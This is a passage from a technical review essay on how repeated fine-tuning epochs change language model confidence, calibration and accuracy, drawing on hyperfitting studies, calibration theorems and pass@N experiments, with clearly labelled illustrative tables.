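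Meanwhile the models became far worse at prediction. On the original texts, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.1 to 103. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its top token rose from 48% to 74%. One of the texts contained the phrase "press coverage of Manchester City". After "Manchester", the base model gave 42% to "United" and 21% to "City", while the hyperfitted model gave them 93% and 2%, although neither "Manchester" nor "United" occurred in the passages it had trained on. A story that continued with "United" would have read well, but this text continued with "City", on which the hyperfitted model had a log loss of 3.9, compared with 1.6 for the base model.

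The hyperfitted models rarely copied the fiction they were trained on. Fewer than 2% of their texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages. When the researchers blocked the models from repeating training text, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only from 42.9% to 41.2%.

What a model becomes confident about depends partly on the arbitrary order of its training passages, so its extra confidence does not come from their content alone. When Carlsson and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the same passages in a different order, the resulting models disagreed about the most likely next token around 30% of the time. Swapping only two passages had about the same effect.

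### More than sharpening

In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), Li, Ding and colleagues tested whether hyperfitting does anything that lowering the temperature does not. They trained TinyLlama on 2,000 samples for 260 epochs and compared it with a base model whose temperature they lowered to about 0.59, so that the two had nearly the same average entropy. They measured variety as the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by its total number of tokens. The base model scored 0.40, no better than before its temperature was lowered, and the hyperfitted model scored 0.68.

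That comparison is weaker than it looks, because temperature cannot change which token greedy decoding chooses, so the cooled model was almost bound to produce the same repetitive text as before. A count of how often the ranking of tokens changed is better evidence, since no temperature setting can alter that ranking. By epoch 60, about 38% of the tokens that the hyperfitted model chose had not been the base model's first choice. In a later sample of 256 choices the figure was 39%, and a third of those changed choices had ranked below the base model's top ten.

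The reordering also depends on context. Li and colleagues took the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank and gave them a fixed boost in the base model. Even a tiny boost increased repetition, and a large one made the model repeat itself in loops. So hyperfitting must do something more selective than raise the probability of unusual words in every context.

On fixed texts by human writers, many of the tokens promoted from ranks two to ten were near-synonyms or small changes of style. Replacing one synonym with another matters much less for calibration than replacing one fact with another. The study cannot show how often facts change, because it measured variety and resemblance to human text but not factual accuracy.

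Training on a few stories can improve the ranking of tokens in news articles. Carlsson and colleagues propose that a model under pressure to reach almost zero training loss learns to put acceptable tokens at the top in general, which they call top-rank encouragement. They argue that bad candidates can remain near the top at moderate loss but not at very low loss. The follow-up confirms that the ranking changes, but neither paper tests whether this pressure is the cause.

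### Repetition and reasoning

A program can check a reasoning model's final answers, so a preference for polished prose cannot explain an improvement. Kopiczko and colleagues trained three base models on long worked solutions, with 51,200 updates in every run. The table gives average accuracy on competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column shows how often Olmo3 7B's most likely token matched the next token in its training examples.

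| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Olmo3 match on training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | **29.1%** | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | **37.6%** | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | **38.8%** | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

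Every model's accuracy more than doubled before leveling off or falling. The gains stopped around when a model could reproduce its training examples almost perfectly. Over the same range, Olmo3's validation loss rose and the entropy of its predictions on held-out solutions fell, so by the usual signs it was badly overfitted. The researchers chose each learning rate for the single-epoch run, which should have favored that run if anything.

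*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage in a larger model. With 640 updates and batches of 32 examples, eight passes over about 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. Eight passes over all 20,000, with batches eight times as large, gave 66.0%, so additional examples were still useful when training repeated them.

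They also found that sixteen epochs did no general harm when the learning rate decayed over the run. When they doubled the rate and held it constant, scores eventually fell on most benchmarks, including the mathematics the model was being trained on. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor measure of how intensively a model has been trained.

### Learning to finish

Much of the reasoning gain comes from the model finishing more of its solutions. Unfinished solutions get no credit, and Kopiczko and colleagues capped each attempt at 30,000 tokens. Olmo3 7B finished 24% of its attempts after one epoch and about 89% after 32 epochs.

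Their detailed results for GPQA, with 792 attempts per model, make it possible to separate finishing from being right:

| Epochs | Finished | Correct | Finished but wrong | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 105 | 139 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 | 223 | 265 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 | 317 | 464 | 40.6% |

The number of correct answers tripled, but accuracy among finished attempts barely changed. The sixteen-epoch model finished 781 attempts. At the first model's 43.0% accuracy, it would have answered 336 of them correctly, slightly more than it did. By this calculation, the whole gain came from finishing attempts more often.

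The one-epoch model may, however, have finished mainly easier questions. If so, keeping accuracy near 41% while also finishing harder ones would take some real improvement in reasoning. Comparing accuracy on the questions both models finished would help separate the effects of termination and better reasoning. Termination is best treated as a large, well-supported part of the explanation, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave the full cause as an open problem.

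For a user, the fourth column matters as much as the third. The number of finished wrong answers rose from 139 to 464. A user may act on a finished wrong answer, but an attempt that runs out of space gives them no final answer to act on. On a benchmark that scores both as zero, the change shows up only as a gain.

Learning to finish fits a broader idea, that SFT mostly teaches form. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use, which they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, repetition would help because a habit such as ending a long argument with an answer takes many passes over the data to learn, even though the model acquired the facts in pretraining.

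An experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues supports this view. They split one set of training solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained a separate model on each group. After sixteen epochs on 400 solutions, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, against 23.4% for the model trained on correct ones. If repetition worked mainly by teaching correct mathematics, the model trained on wrong solutions should have scored lower. But wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, and a solution with a wrong answer can still contain plenty of sound reasoning, so the result does not rule out that the models learned from the solutions' content.

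Repetition brought no clear benefit in an experiment where the model already had the skill. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained a base model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and another saw 4,480 solutions once, with the same number of updates. In testing, Sheikh always opened the section where the model reasons, so neither copy had to learn to start reasoning. The first copy solved 95.4% of held-out problems and the second solved 94.6%, compared with 94.7% for the base model. The format explanation would predict this result, though the base model's high score also left little room for improvement.

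Repeating the solutions did do harm, but it appeared only later, when Sheikh gave both copies one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning that taught no mathematics. The copy trained on each solution once stayed at 94.8%, while the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%. After a short round at three times the learning rate, the repeated-solution copy fell to 59.3% and the other did not change. A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems equally often, but with a different solution most times, and it was not harmed. The damage therefore came from repeating the same texts rather than from the small number of problems alone.

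Sharpening alone does not seem to explain this fragility either. Sheikh sharpened another model three-quarters as much without repeating any solutions, and it survived both harsh rounds. Five updates on new worked solutions, 160 examples in all, restored almost all of the lost ability. A developer who compared the copies' accuracy only at the end of SFT would have had no reason to expect any of this.

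## Why would extra epochs distort a model's probabilities?

A model can always lower its log loss on a memorized example by giving the right token more probability. Once it has few mistakes left to correct in its training set, it reduces training loss mainly by raising its confidence. Doing so changes weights that also produce its probabilities for new questions.

### How confidence grows after the mistakes are gone

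Each training step raises the logit of the right token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. It lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The factor 1 − p is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, but it never reaches zero, because softmax gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the gap between logits is infinite.

Early in training, the model has to learn which token belongs on top in which context. When the right token leads in every training example, a much cruder change also lowers the loss, which is to enlarge all the logits. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the right one leads by 2 on every memorized example. On new examples the right token leads by 1 in three cases out of four and trails by 1 in the fourth. Multiplying every logit by the same number then has these effects:

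| Logits multiplied by | Training loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out confidence | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 75% | 0.88 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 75% | 0.98 | 1.018 |

Training loss almost vanishes, while on new examples the model becomes badly overconfident without becoming any more accurate.

Real training changes more than the scale of the logits. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed a simple case, a linear model that can classify all its training examples correctly. No finite weights minimize its log loss, so gradient descent keeps enlarging them, but more and more slowly. When the correct answer's logit exceeds the alternative's by m, the gradient is about e^(−m), so m grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

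Meanwhile, the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the widest margin, which can make the model more accurate on new examples. But if that final boundary misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss still rises without limit, because the model becomes ever more confident in that mistake.

In the same paper, an image classifier was trained for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The overall size of its weights (their norm) doubled.

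A language model that can reproduce its fine-tuning examples is under the same pressure, and Kopiczko and colleagues' Olmo3 model matched essentially every training token after 32 epochs. But the theorem does not show how far confidence moves in practice. SFT usually ends after a few epochs, often with a shrinking learning rate. Developers also tend to use the Adam optimizer, which Soudry and colleagues found can settle on a different boundary from gradient descent.

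During the first epoch, the model predicts each example before it has trained on it, so excess confidence raises its loss just as it would on held-out data. From the second epoch on, the model predicts partly from memory of the answer, so the same excess confidence lowers its loss.

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) tested a related prediction, that confidence should rise faster than accuracy when a model is trained on questions it can already answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions of this kind. Test accuracy leveled off by step 200, but confidence kept rising and exceeded 85% on both right and wrong answers. When they trained the model on questions it could not already answer, accuracy and confidence rose together.

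### When accuracy improves and log loss gets worse

Guo and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2017, with a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. At epoch 250 they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, and test error and log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then climbed for the rest of the run, while error fell from 29% to 27%. They attributed this to the network overfitting in its probabilities before overfitting in its choice of category.

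Guo and colleagues also varied weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Increasing it kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. This fits the mechanism, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits, but they did not claim to have identified the cause.

The same split appears when researchers fine-tune language models as classifiers. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) describes training a Turkish version of BERT, an older kind of language model, to detect stigma about stuttering. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, but the classification score peaked at epoch 15.

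An invented pair of checkpoints shows how both changes can happen at once:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Log loss | Log loss with confidence reset to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Late | 74% | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.817 | 0.573 |

The late checkpoint has better answers than the earlier one, but its validation loss is higher because its confidence is worse. It gives its answers a probability of 0.95, but only 74% of them are right. The 26% that are wrong contribute 0.779 of its 0.817 loss. Replacing 0.95 with 0.74 lowers the loss to 0.573, which makes the late checkpoint the better predictor.

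Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call the removable part of the loss (here 0.244) calibration error and the rest refinement error, which is uncertainty minus resolution in Murphy's decomposition. They tracked both in an image classifier and found that neither was at its lowest when validation loss was, and that refinement error was still falling. A likelihood optimum is therefore a compromise between the two, and a checkpoint saved there may already be somewhat miscalibrated.

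The paper uses a simple model that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points to show how further training can distort confidence without changing the error rate. A number, a, measures how well the model's boundary lines up with the best possible one, and the length of the model's weight vector measures its confidence. The model is calibrated when the two are equal. With a = 2, it misclassifies 16% of points. If further training doubles the length from 2 to 4 without moving the boundary, the error rate stays at 16%, but every logit becomes twice as large as it should be.

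Rising confidence does harm mainly when it extends to answers the model gets wrong. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided images into two groups by whether an early checkpoint had high or low confidence on them. With more training, confidence on the low-confidence group rose until it approached that on the other group. The early checkpoint's confidence had carried information about which images were hard, and later training largely erased it.

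Noisy training data make the problem worse. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, trained classifiers on photographs, about 40% of which were mislabeled. After each epoch, they found the temperature that minimized loss on held-out data. This temperature rose during training, which means the logits were increasingly too large. After they applied it, loss and error moved together again.

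Their definition of noise includes unpredictable outcomes, such as which of several good words a writer will use next, so even a flawless set of example answers is noisy. A model that memorizes one writer's choice of "however" over "but" learns to be certain of that choice, even though the two words were about equally likely.

This kind of overconfidence is not inevitable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image classifiers and found that several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of Guo's time. Architecture seemed to matter more than size or the amount of pretraining. But with the number of pretraining images held constant, training one family for longer made its models more accurate and worse calibrated. Extra training again hurt calibration, but the size of the effect depends on the model, so figures from 2017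 can't be assumed to hold for a current language model.

### The calibration generalization gap

An overtrained model can be overconfident on new questions while being perfectly calibrated on old ones. If it gives 99.9% to its training answers and gets 99.9% of them right, its training ECE is zero. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, use this to split the error:

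test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The inequality is true of any two numbers, but two experimental findings make it informative. Training ECE stayed near zero throughout training, even while the networks were making many mistakes on their training data. The second term, the calibration generalization gap, was never larger than the ordinary generalization gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. Together, these findings mean that a model should be well calibrated if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples.

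One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of repetition. Researchers trained a network to tell cars from trucks, using the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. At first, its expected calibration error (ECE) on test images was below 0.05, although it still got more than 20% of them wrong. After about 1,000 batches, the gap between test error and training error began to grow, and the network's confidence rose above 90% on most predictions. By the end, training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE was close to the test error rate. When a network received new images in every epoch, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

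A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, because its confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 1 minus its error rate. The late checkpoint in the earlier table was approaching this end point. If it gets every training question right and 74% of new ones, its generalization gap is 0.26, and its ECE of 0.21 is within the bound.

However, the bound only limits how bad calibration can be, so a model with a large generalization gap may still be well calibrated. Carrell and colleagues also measured image classifiers, where each input has one label, and did not prove that the bound holds in general. For SFT, their result is a reason to worry about a model that reproduces its training answers perfectly, but it does not provide an estimate of that model's ECE.

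### Calibration as a loss that no remapping can lower

Training should make a network calibrated, at least on its training data. If the network gave 90% confidence to answers that were right 80% of the time, lowering those confidences to 80% would reduce its loss, and training would probably find such a simple change.

Błasiok and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Let f be the model's probability that an event will happen, for instance that its answer is right. A remapping κ is any rule that replaces each value of f with another, such as "turn every 0.95 into 0.74". For a strictly proper loss, the model is perfectly calibrated if and only if

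average loss of f ≤ average loss of κ(f), for every remapping κ

The proof covers one confidence level at a time. If the model is calibrated, a fraction v of the answers with confidence v are right. Because the loss is proper, replacing v with any other value cannot lower the loss. If the model is miscalibrated, then at some confidence level v the fraction of right answers is a different value, a, and replacing v with a lowers the loss.

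Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the researchers also proved an approximate version. They allow only gradual remappings, in which nearby confidences move by similar amounts. Let g be the largest reduction in Brier score that such a remapping can achieve, and let s be a smoothed calibration error, defined as the largest average of

(outcome − confidence) × weight

where the weight lies between −1 and 1 and changes gradually with confidence. Then

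s² ≤ g ≤ 2s

To prove the left side, we can shift each confidence by s times its weight, using the weights that give an error of s. Expanding the square shows that this lowers the Brier score by at least s². For the late checkpoint, the reduction is exactly s². Its error s is 0.21, and moving its confidence from 0.95 to 0.74 lowers its Brier score from 0.2365 to 0.1924, a reduction of 0.0441, or 0.21².

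A similar result holds for log loss if the remapping acts on the logits and moves them by no more than 4. In that case, the smoothed calibration error s is at most the square root of g/2, where g is the most that any such gradual remapping can reduce log loss. For example, if g is no more than 0.02, s cannot exceed 0.1.

The losses in these theorems are averages over the whole population of questions, which a developer estimates from held-out data. To conclude from the theorems that a trained model is calibrated, one must also assume that training leaves no easy way to reduce held-out loss, a condition the researchers call local optimality. They describe their arguments for this assumption as partly speculative. It is most plausible when a model is trained for a single epoch on a huge corpus, because training loss and held-out loss are then nearly the same. Training for many epochs on a small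 dataset can remove every easy improvement in training loss and still leave large ones in held-out loss.

### From confidence scores to written answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the theorem to open questions, where the model's confidence is the total probability of the largest group of answers with the same meaning. Here, a remapping multiplies the probability of every answer in that group by the same factor, which depends only on the group's total probability, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. This confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such remapping lowers the model's average log loss on held-out answers.

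For example, suppose that on many questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one claim, and the claim is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each way of stating that claim by about 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the claim's total probability to 60%. This reduces the average log loss on those questions by 0.023. It doesn't change the relative probabilities of different phrasings of the same claim, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

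The explanation for why calibration should arise in practice again assumes local optimality, but adds a condition. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a Paris-type answer less likely it has to adjust its first token. It can learn to do that only if it can predict, before it begins, how likely it is to answer Paris. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but less so for a long mathematics problem, where the answer is not determined until the model has worked through the steps. Measurements on base models mostly agreed with these predictions.

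SFT minimizes log loss, so this theory covers it in principle, but only if the model is locally optimal on the questions used to measure calibration. A model fine-tuned on customer-service replies can have no easy way to reduce its loss on held-out replies and still be miscalibrated on trivia.

### What a rise in validation loss can mean

Extra epochs past the likelihood optimum weaken the reason for expecting calibration, but they don't prove that the model has lost it. An earlier checkpoint has lower held-out loss, but returning to it may change billions of weights. The theorem concerns only remappings of confidence, so the checkpoint's lower loss doesn't show that the later model is miscalibrated.

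In a language model, the excess loss may not concern the answers at all. The log loss of a written answer splits exactly into two parts:

−ln P(string) = −ln P(claim) − ln P(string, given the claim)

In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.76 to "Charles Darwin" and 0.15 to "Darwin", for a total of 0.91 on the claim. If the held-out answer is "Charles Darwin", the loss is 0.274, of which 0.094 comes from the claim and 0.180 from the wording.

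The next table compares a hypothetical checkpoint at the optimum with three later ones. Each question has two possible answers. The model gets 90% right on the easy half of the questions and 50% right on the hard half. The held-out answers are split evenly between two wordings.

| Checkpoint | Confidence on easy half | Confidence on hard half | Share of favorite wording | Answer loss | Wording loss | Validation loss | ECE |
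|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Narrower wording | 0.90 | 0.50 | 71% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Overconfident answers | 0.90 | 0.79 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0.145 |
| Lost discrimination | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 0 |

Validation loss rises by the same amount in all three cases, but only one of the later checkpoints is miscalibrated. The last one no longer distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, and ECE does not detect this.

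Existing results on fine-tuning often cannot show whether a model has narrowed its wording or become overconfident in its answers. In the runs by O'Neill and colleagues, an automatic judge rated the answers after eight epochs as good as or better than those after two, even though validation loss had risen steeply. The rise therefore did not come from visibly worse answers. But the judge scored only the text, which can be the same in either case.

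There are reasons to expect excess loss in both a model's wording and its facts. Wording leaves the most room for it, because that is where writers differ most unpredictably. But log loss treats a token that carries a fact the same way as one that carries style. The hyperfitted Llama model that put 93% on "United" after "Manchester", for example, had become overconfident about which football club a news story was discussing. We can't use image classifiers to work out how much of the excess loss falls on each, because a classifier outputs only a label, so all its excess loss is in its answers.

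### Refitting confidence on held-out data

The theorem also suggests how to tell the cases apart. If miscalibration is loss that a remapping can remove, a developer can fit the best remapping and measure how much the loss falls. Berta and colleagues did this after every epoch, using a single temperature as the remapping. The loss removed estimates calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates refinement error.

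A temperature is also easy to fit. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that log loss is a convex function of 1 divided by the temperature, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It also shows that at the best temperature, the model's actual loss equals its expected loss, which is the loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. The late checkpoint has an expected loss of 0.199 and an actual loss of 0.817. If its questions have two possible answers, a temperature of about 2.8 lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.74 and makes both losses 0.573.

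A single temperature can correct only a general tendency to be too sure or too unsure. For checkpoint B in the scoring-rule example, correcting each confidence level separately reduced log loss by 0.036, but the best single temperature, about 1.4, reduces it by only 0.019. A more flexible remapping can correct more of the error but can also fit chance patterns in a small sample, so the developer should fit it on one part of the held-out data and measure the improvement on another. Even a single temperature can fail with too few examples, because if the model happens to get them all right, fitting pushes the temperature toward zero and makes the model even more confident.

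For written answers, which probabilities are refitted matters more than the method used to refit them. Suppose that each answer from the checkpoint with narrower wording has one token for the claim and another for the phrasing. A single temperature fitted to both tokens is about 1.6, because the model puts too much probability on its preferred phrasing. Applying that temperature to the claim lowers confidence on easy questions from 0.90 to 0.79, although 90% of those answers are right. A fitted token temperature above 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model's claims are overconfident, and applying it can worsen answer-level confidence that was already well calibrated.

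A better test remaps answer-level confidence, estimated from agreement among samples, and compares the checkpoint at the optimum with the later one. The Brier score is safer than log loss for this test, because if all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the estimated confidence is 1 and the log loss is infinite. If remapping removes much more loss from the later checkpoint, the extra epochs have made its answers miscalibrated. If remapping removes no more loss from the later checkpoint but the remaining loss is higher, either accuracy or discrimination has declined, and comparing the two checkpoints' accuracy shows which. If validation loss has risen but the answer-level score has not worsened, the model has most likely concentrated its probability on fewer ways of phrasing its answers.

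## What happens to confidence and calibration as epochs are added?

Few studies have tracked a language model's confidence during fine-tuning. Nearly all of them found that confidence keeps rising, often after accuracy has leveled off. How much harm this does is less clear, because the studies measured different things and most trained models for narrow tasks.

### Many attempts at one problem

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, training it to write only the final answer, without any working. After every epoch, they tested it on 500 other problems using pass@N, in which a problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's N answers is right. This measure is useful when a program can check the answers, as in formal proof,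 because wrong answers then do little harm. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3 70B.

| Epoch | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@256 | 8B, pass@4K | 70B, pass@1 | 70B, pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% | 5.9% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% | 6.9% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% | 8.2% | 72.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% | 7.9% | 65.9% |

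With each epoch, the smaller model became more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve within about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%.

To see how both can happen, suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p. The probability that at least one of N attempts is right is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. This rises with p, so for a single problem, a better pass@1 means a better pass@N. With two problems, one model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@N. A model that always gets the first problem right and never the second has a pass@N of 50% for every N. A less confident model with a 10% chance of getting each problem right on any attempt has a pass@1 of only 10%, but its pass@7 is 52% and its pass@16 is 81%.

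Chen and colleagues argue that extra epochs push a model from hesitation toward the all-or-nothing pattern. To test this, they recorded the probability the model gave its greedy answer. These probabilities rose over the four epochs, and by the end only a small fraction of the highly confident answers were right. An answer such as "12" can hardly be reworded, so the model had become overconfident about the answer itself.

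The model's more probable answers were still more often correct. Across its sixteen most probable answers to each test problem, accuracy fell fairly steadily from the first to the last. The researchers describe such a model as "approximately well calibrated", but this pattern is a form of discrimination, not calibration.

### Why pass@N is a poor measure of calibration

The fall in pass@4K shows overconfidence only when combined with the evidence from the greedy answers, because pass@4K can also fall when an underconfident model becomes better calibrated. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and answer A is right on 70% of similar problems. A model maximizes pass@1 by giving A a probability of 100%, as with the linear score. It maximizes pass@2 by giving A exactly 70%, because the chance of missing twice is (1 − p)², the Brier score, where p is the probability it gives the right answer.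 It maximizes pass@16 by giving A only 51%. A large N therefore rewards a model for spreading its guesses more widely than the evidence justifies.

Another of the researchers' tests shows how much varied guessing can raise pass@4K. They gave the 8B model problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its pass@4K fell from 80.5% after the first epoch to 35.8% after the fourth, while its pass@1 rose from 0.2% to 1.9%. Random picks would score about 98% on pass@4K and 0.1% on pass@1. Since the model's pass@1 after the first epoch was hardly better than random, its high pass@4K came mostly from the variety of its guesses. By the fourth epoch, its guesses were less varied.

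Chen and colleagues' explanation of the overconfidence treats log loss as if minimizing it were equivalent to maximizing pass@1. The two generally differ because log loss is strictly proper, while pass@1 is highest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer. On a memorized example, however, both are best when the right answer has a probability of 1. Their explanation therefore works for a model that has trained long enough to memorize its examples, but not for one that is still predicting new ones.

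Chen and colleagues also found that easy problems do the most harm. At two points in the first epoch, they grouped problems the model had not yet seen by difficulty and calculated whether a small update on a batch from each group would help or hurt pass@256. After 11% of the epoch, problems of every difficulty helped. After 86%, the second-easiest group no longer helped, and the easiest group hurt. The model was already most confident on easy problems, so further training on them corrected little and mainly added confidence. These problems were new to the model, so the harm can begin before any data is repeated. Later epochs add to it by returning to easy problems whose answers the model has already partly learned. They therefore propose a loss that gives less weight to examples on which the model is already confident.

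### Training on worked solutions

The result changed when Chen and colleagues trained the same model on worked solutions, so that it reasoned before answering:

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |

Both pass@16 and pass@64 rose by about ten points between the first and third epochs. By the fifth epoch they had dropped slightly, by not much more than the standard errors. The model's confidence, now estimated from how often its samples reached the same final answer, increased only slightly.

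The difference has two plausible explanations. A direct answer is only a few tokens long, so the model can memorize it in a few passes, while a worked solution takes longer to memorize. A model that reasons can also reach different answers by making different choices along the way, even if it has become quite confident in each token. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

The two experiments also used different batch sizes, 128 for worked solutions and 64 for direct answers, so five epochs on worked solutions took about 470 updates and four epochs on direct answers took 750. The difference in updates cannot explain the whole contrast, because the direct-answer model's pass@16 was already below its starting value after about 560 updates, while the reasoning model's had risen by more than ten points after 470. But a longer run on worked solutions might have shown a decline too.

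Kopiczko and colleagues found large gains from training repeatedly on long solutions, which fits the pattern for reasoning. That pattern may not extend to all long outputs, since in *Don't Repeat Yourself* training past the likelihood optimum brought no clear gain in large batches of sampled programs, which are also long.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Confident in a Confidence Score* covers a much wider range of models and tasks. The researchers fine-tuned six models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to translate English into Afrikaans, answer questions about a passage, or solve grade-school mathematics problems. They calculated twelve confidence scores for each model and task, for a total of 216 combinations, and evaluated them using the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures discrimination.

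After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly). The researchers conclude that a developer cannot predict how fine-tuning will change the usefulness of confidence scores.

However, the nearly even split comes partly from how the scores are defined. According to an appendix, some scores, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, are higher when the model is less confident. For these scores, a fall in PRR means that discrimination has improved. For average token probability, PRR rose in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task and fell in five. For average token entropy, it fell in the same 13 and rose in the same five. Both scores thus show better discrimination in 13 pairings and worse in five, but together they add 18 cases to each side of the count. The totals of 112 and 104 are therefore weak evidence on whether fine-tuning usually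 helps or harms discrimination.

Token probability, used on its own, became better at ranking answers in 11 of the 12 pairings for translation and passage questions, but worse in four of the six pairings for mathematics.

Even these figures are weak evidence about extra epochs, because before fine-tuning the models often continued the text instead of attempting the task. Comparing the first epoch with the final checkpoint is more relevant. PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of those falls were statistically significant. The final checkpoint was also not overtrained, because each run, though allowed up to 200 epochs, stopped when its score on 100 held-out examples had failed to improve for two epochs.

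They also trained models for ten epochs and measured PRR after each one. The biggest drop between consecutive epochs was large, at 0.290, but it was the biggest of nearly 2,000 epoch-to-epoch changes, so chance probably contributed to its size. The best confidence score can also change during training. For the 14-billion-parameter model on translation, the ratio between the probabilities of its best and lower-ranked candidate translations worked well in the first epochs, but the sum of the candidates' probabilities worked better later. A developer who chooses a confidence score on an early checkpoint should test it again on the one they release.

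Another experiment comes closer to isolating repetition by keeping the number of updates at 2,500 while varying the training set from 100 to 2,000 examples. With the usual batch size of eight, this means 200 passes over the smallest set and ten over the largest. PRR differed significantly between set sizes in only 13 of the 216 combinations. Heavy repetition did not usually destroy the ranking, but each setting had just three runs, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects.

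Confidence, measured by average token log probability, rose over the ten epochs, although not for every answer. From one epoch to the next, between 51% and 68% of outputs gained confidence, depending on the model and task. Outputs often gained confidence without getting better. For Llama 3.1 8B on passage questions, this happened with 45% of outputs, while 8% gained confidence and improved. Some of the 45% may already have been right, so the figure does not measure overconfidence directly.

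The researchers also compared pairs of answers that token probability ranked correctly at one epoch and incorrectly at the next. In 10 of the 18 model-task pairings, this happened more often because the order of confidence flipped while the order of quality stayed the same. For the two smallest models, on passage questions and mathematics, the answers' quality scores often did not change. Confidence was also slightly higher on questions that resembled the training examples. A fine-tuned model's confidence may therefore partly reflect how familiar a question looks, which is useful only when familiar questions are also the ones it gets right.

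The paper's claim that scores based on agreement between samples tend to become underconfident warrants more caution. The underlying score measures disagreement, so it falls when a model's samples become more alike. If the researchers did not reverse its sign for this analysis, they counted rising agreement as falling confidence.

### The gap between confidence and accuracy

Researchers need a measure such as expected calibration error (ECE) to tell whether confidence has become too high. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) published an early study of this kind, *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and T5, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive, and tracked accuracy, confidence and ECE by training step. At first, accuracy and confidence rose at different speeds, and ECE rose or fell depending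 on which was rising faster. Once accuracy leveled off, confidence kept rising, and so did ECE.

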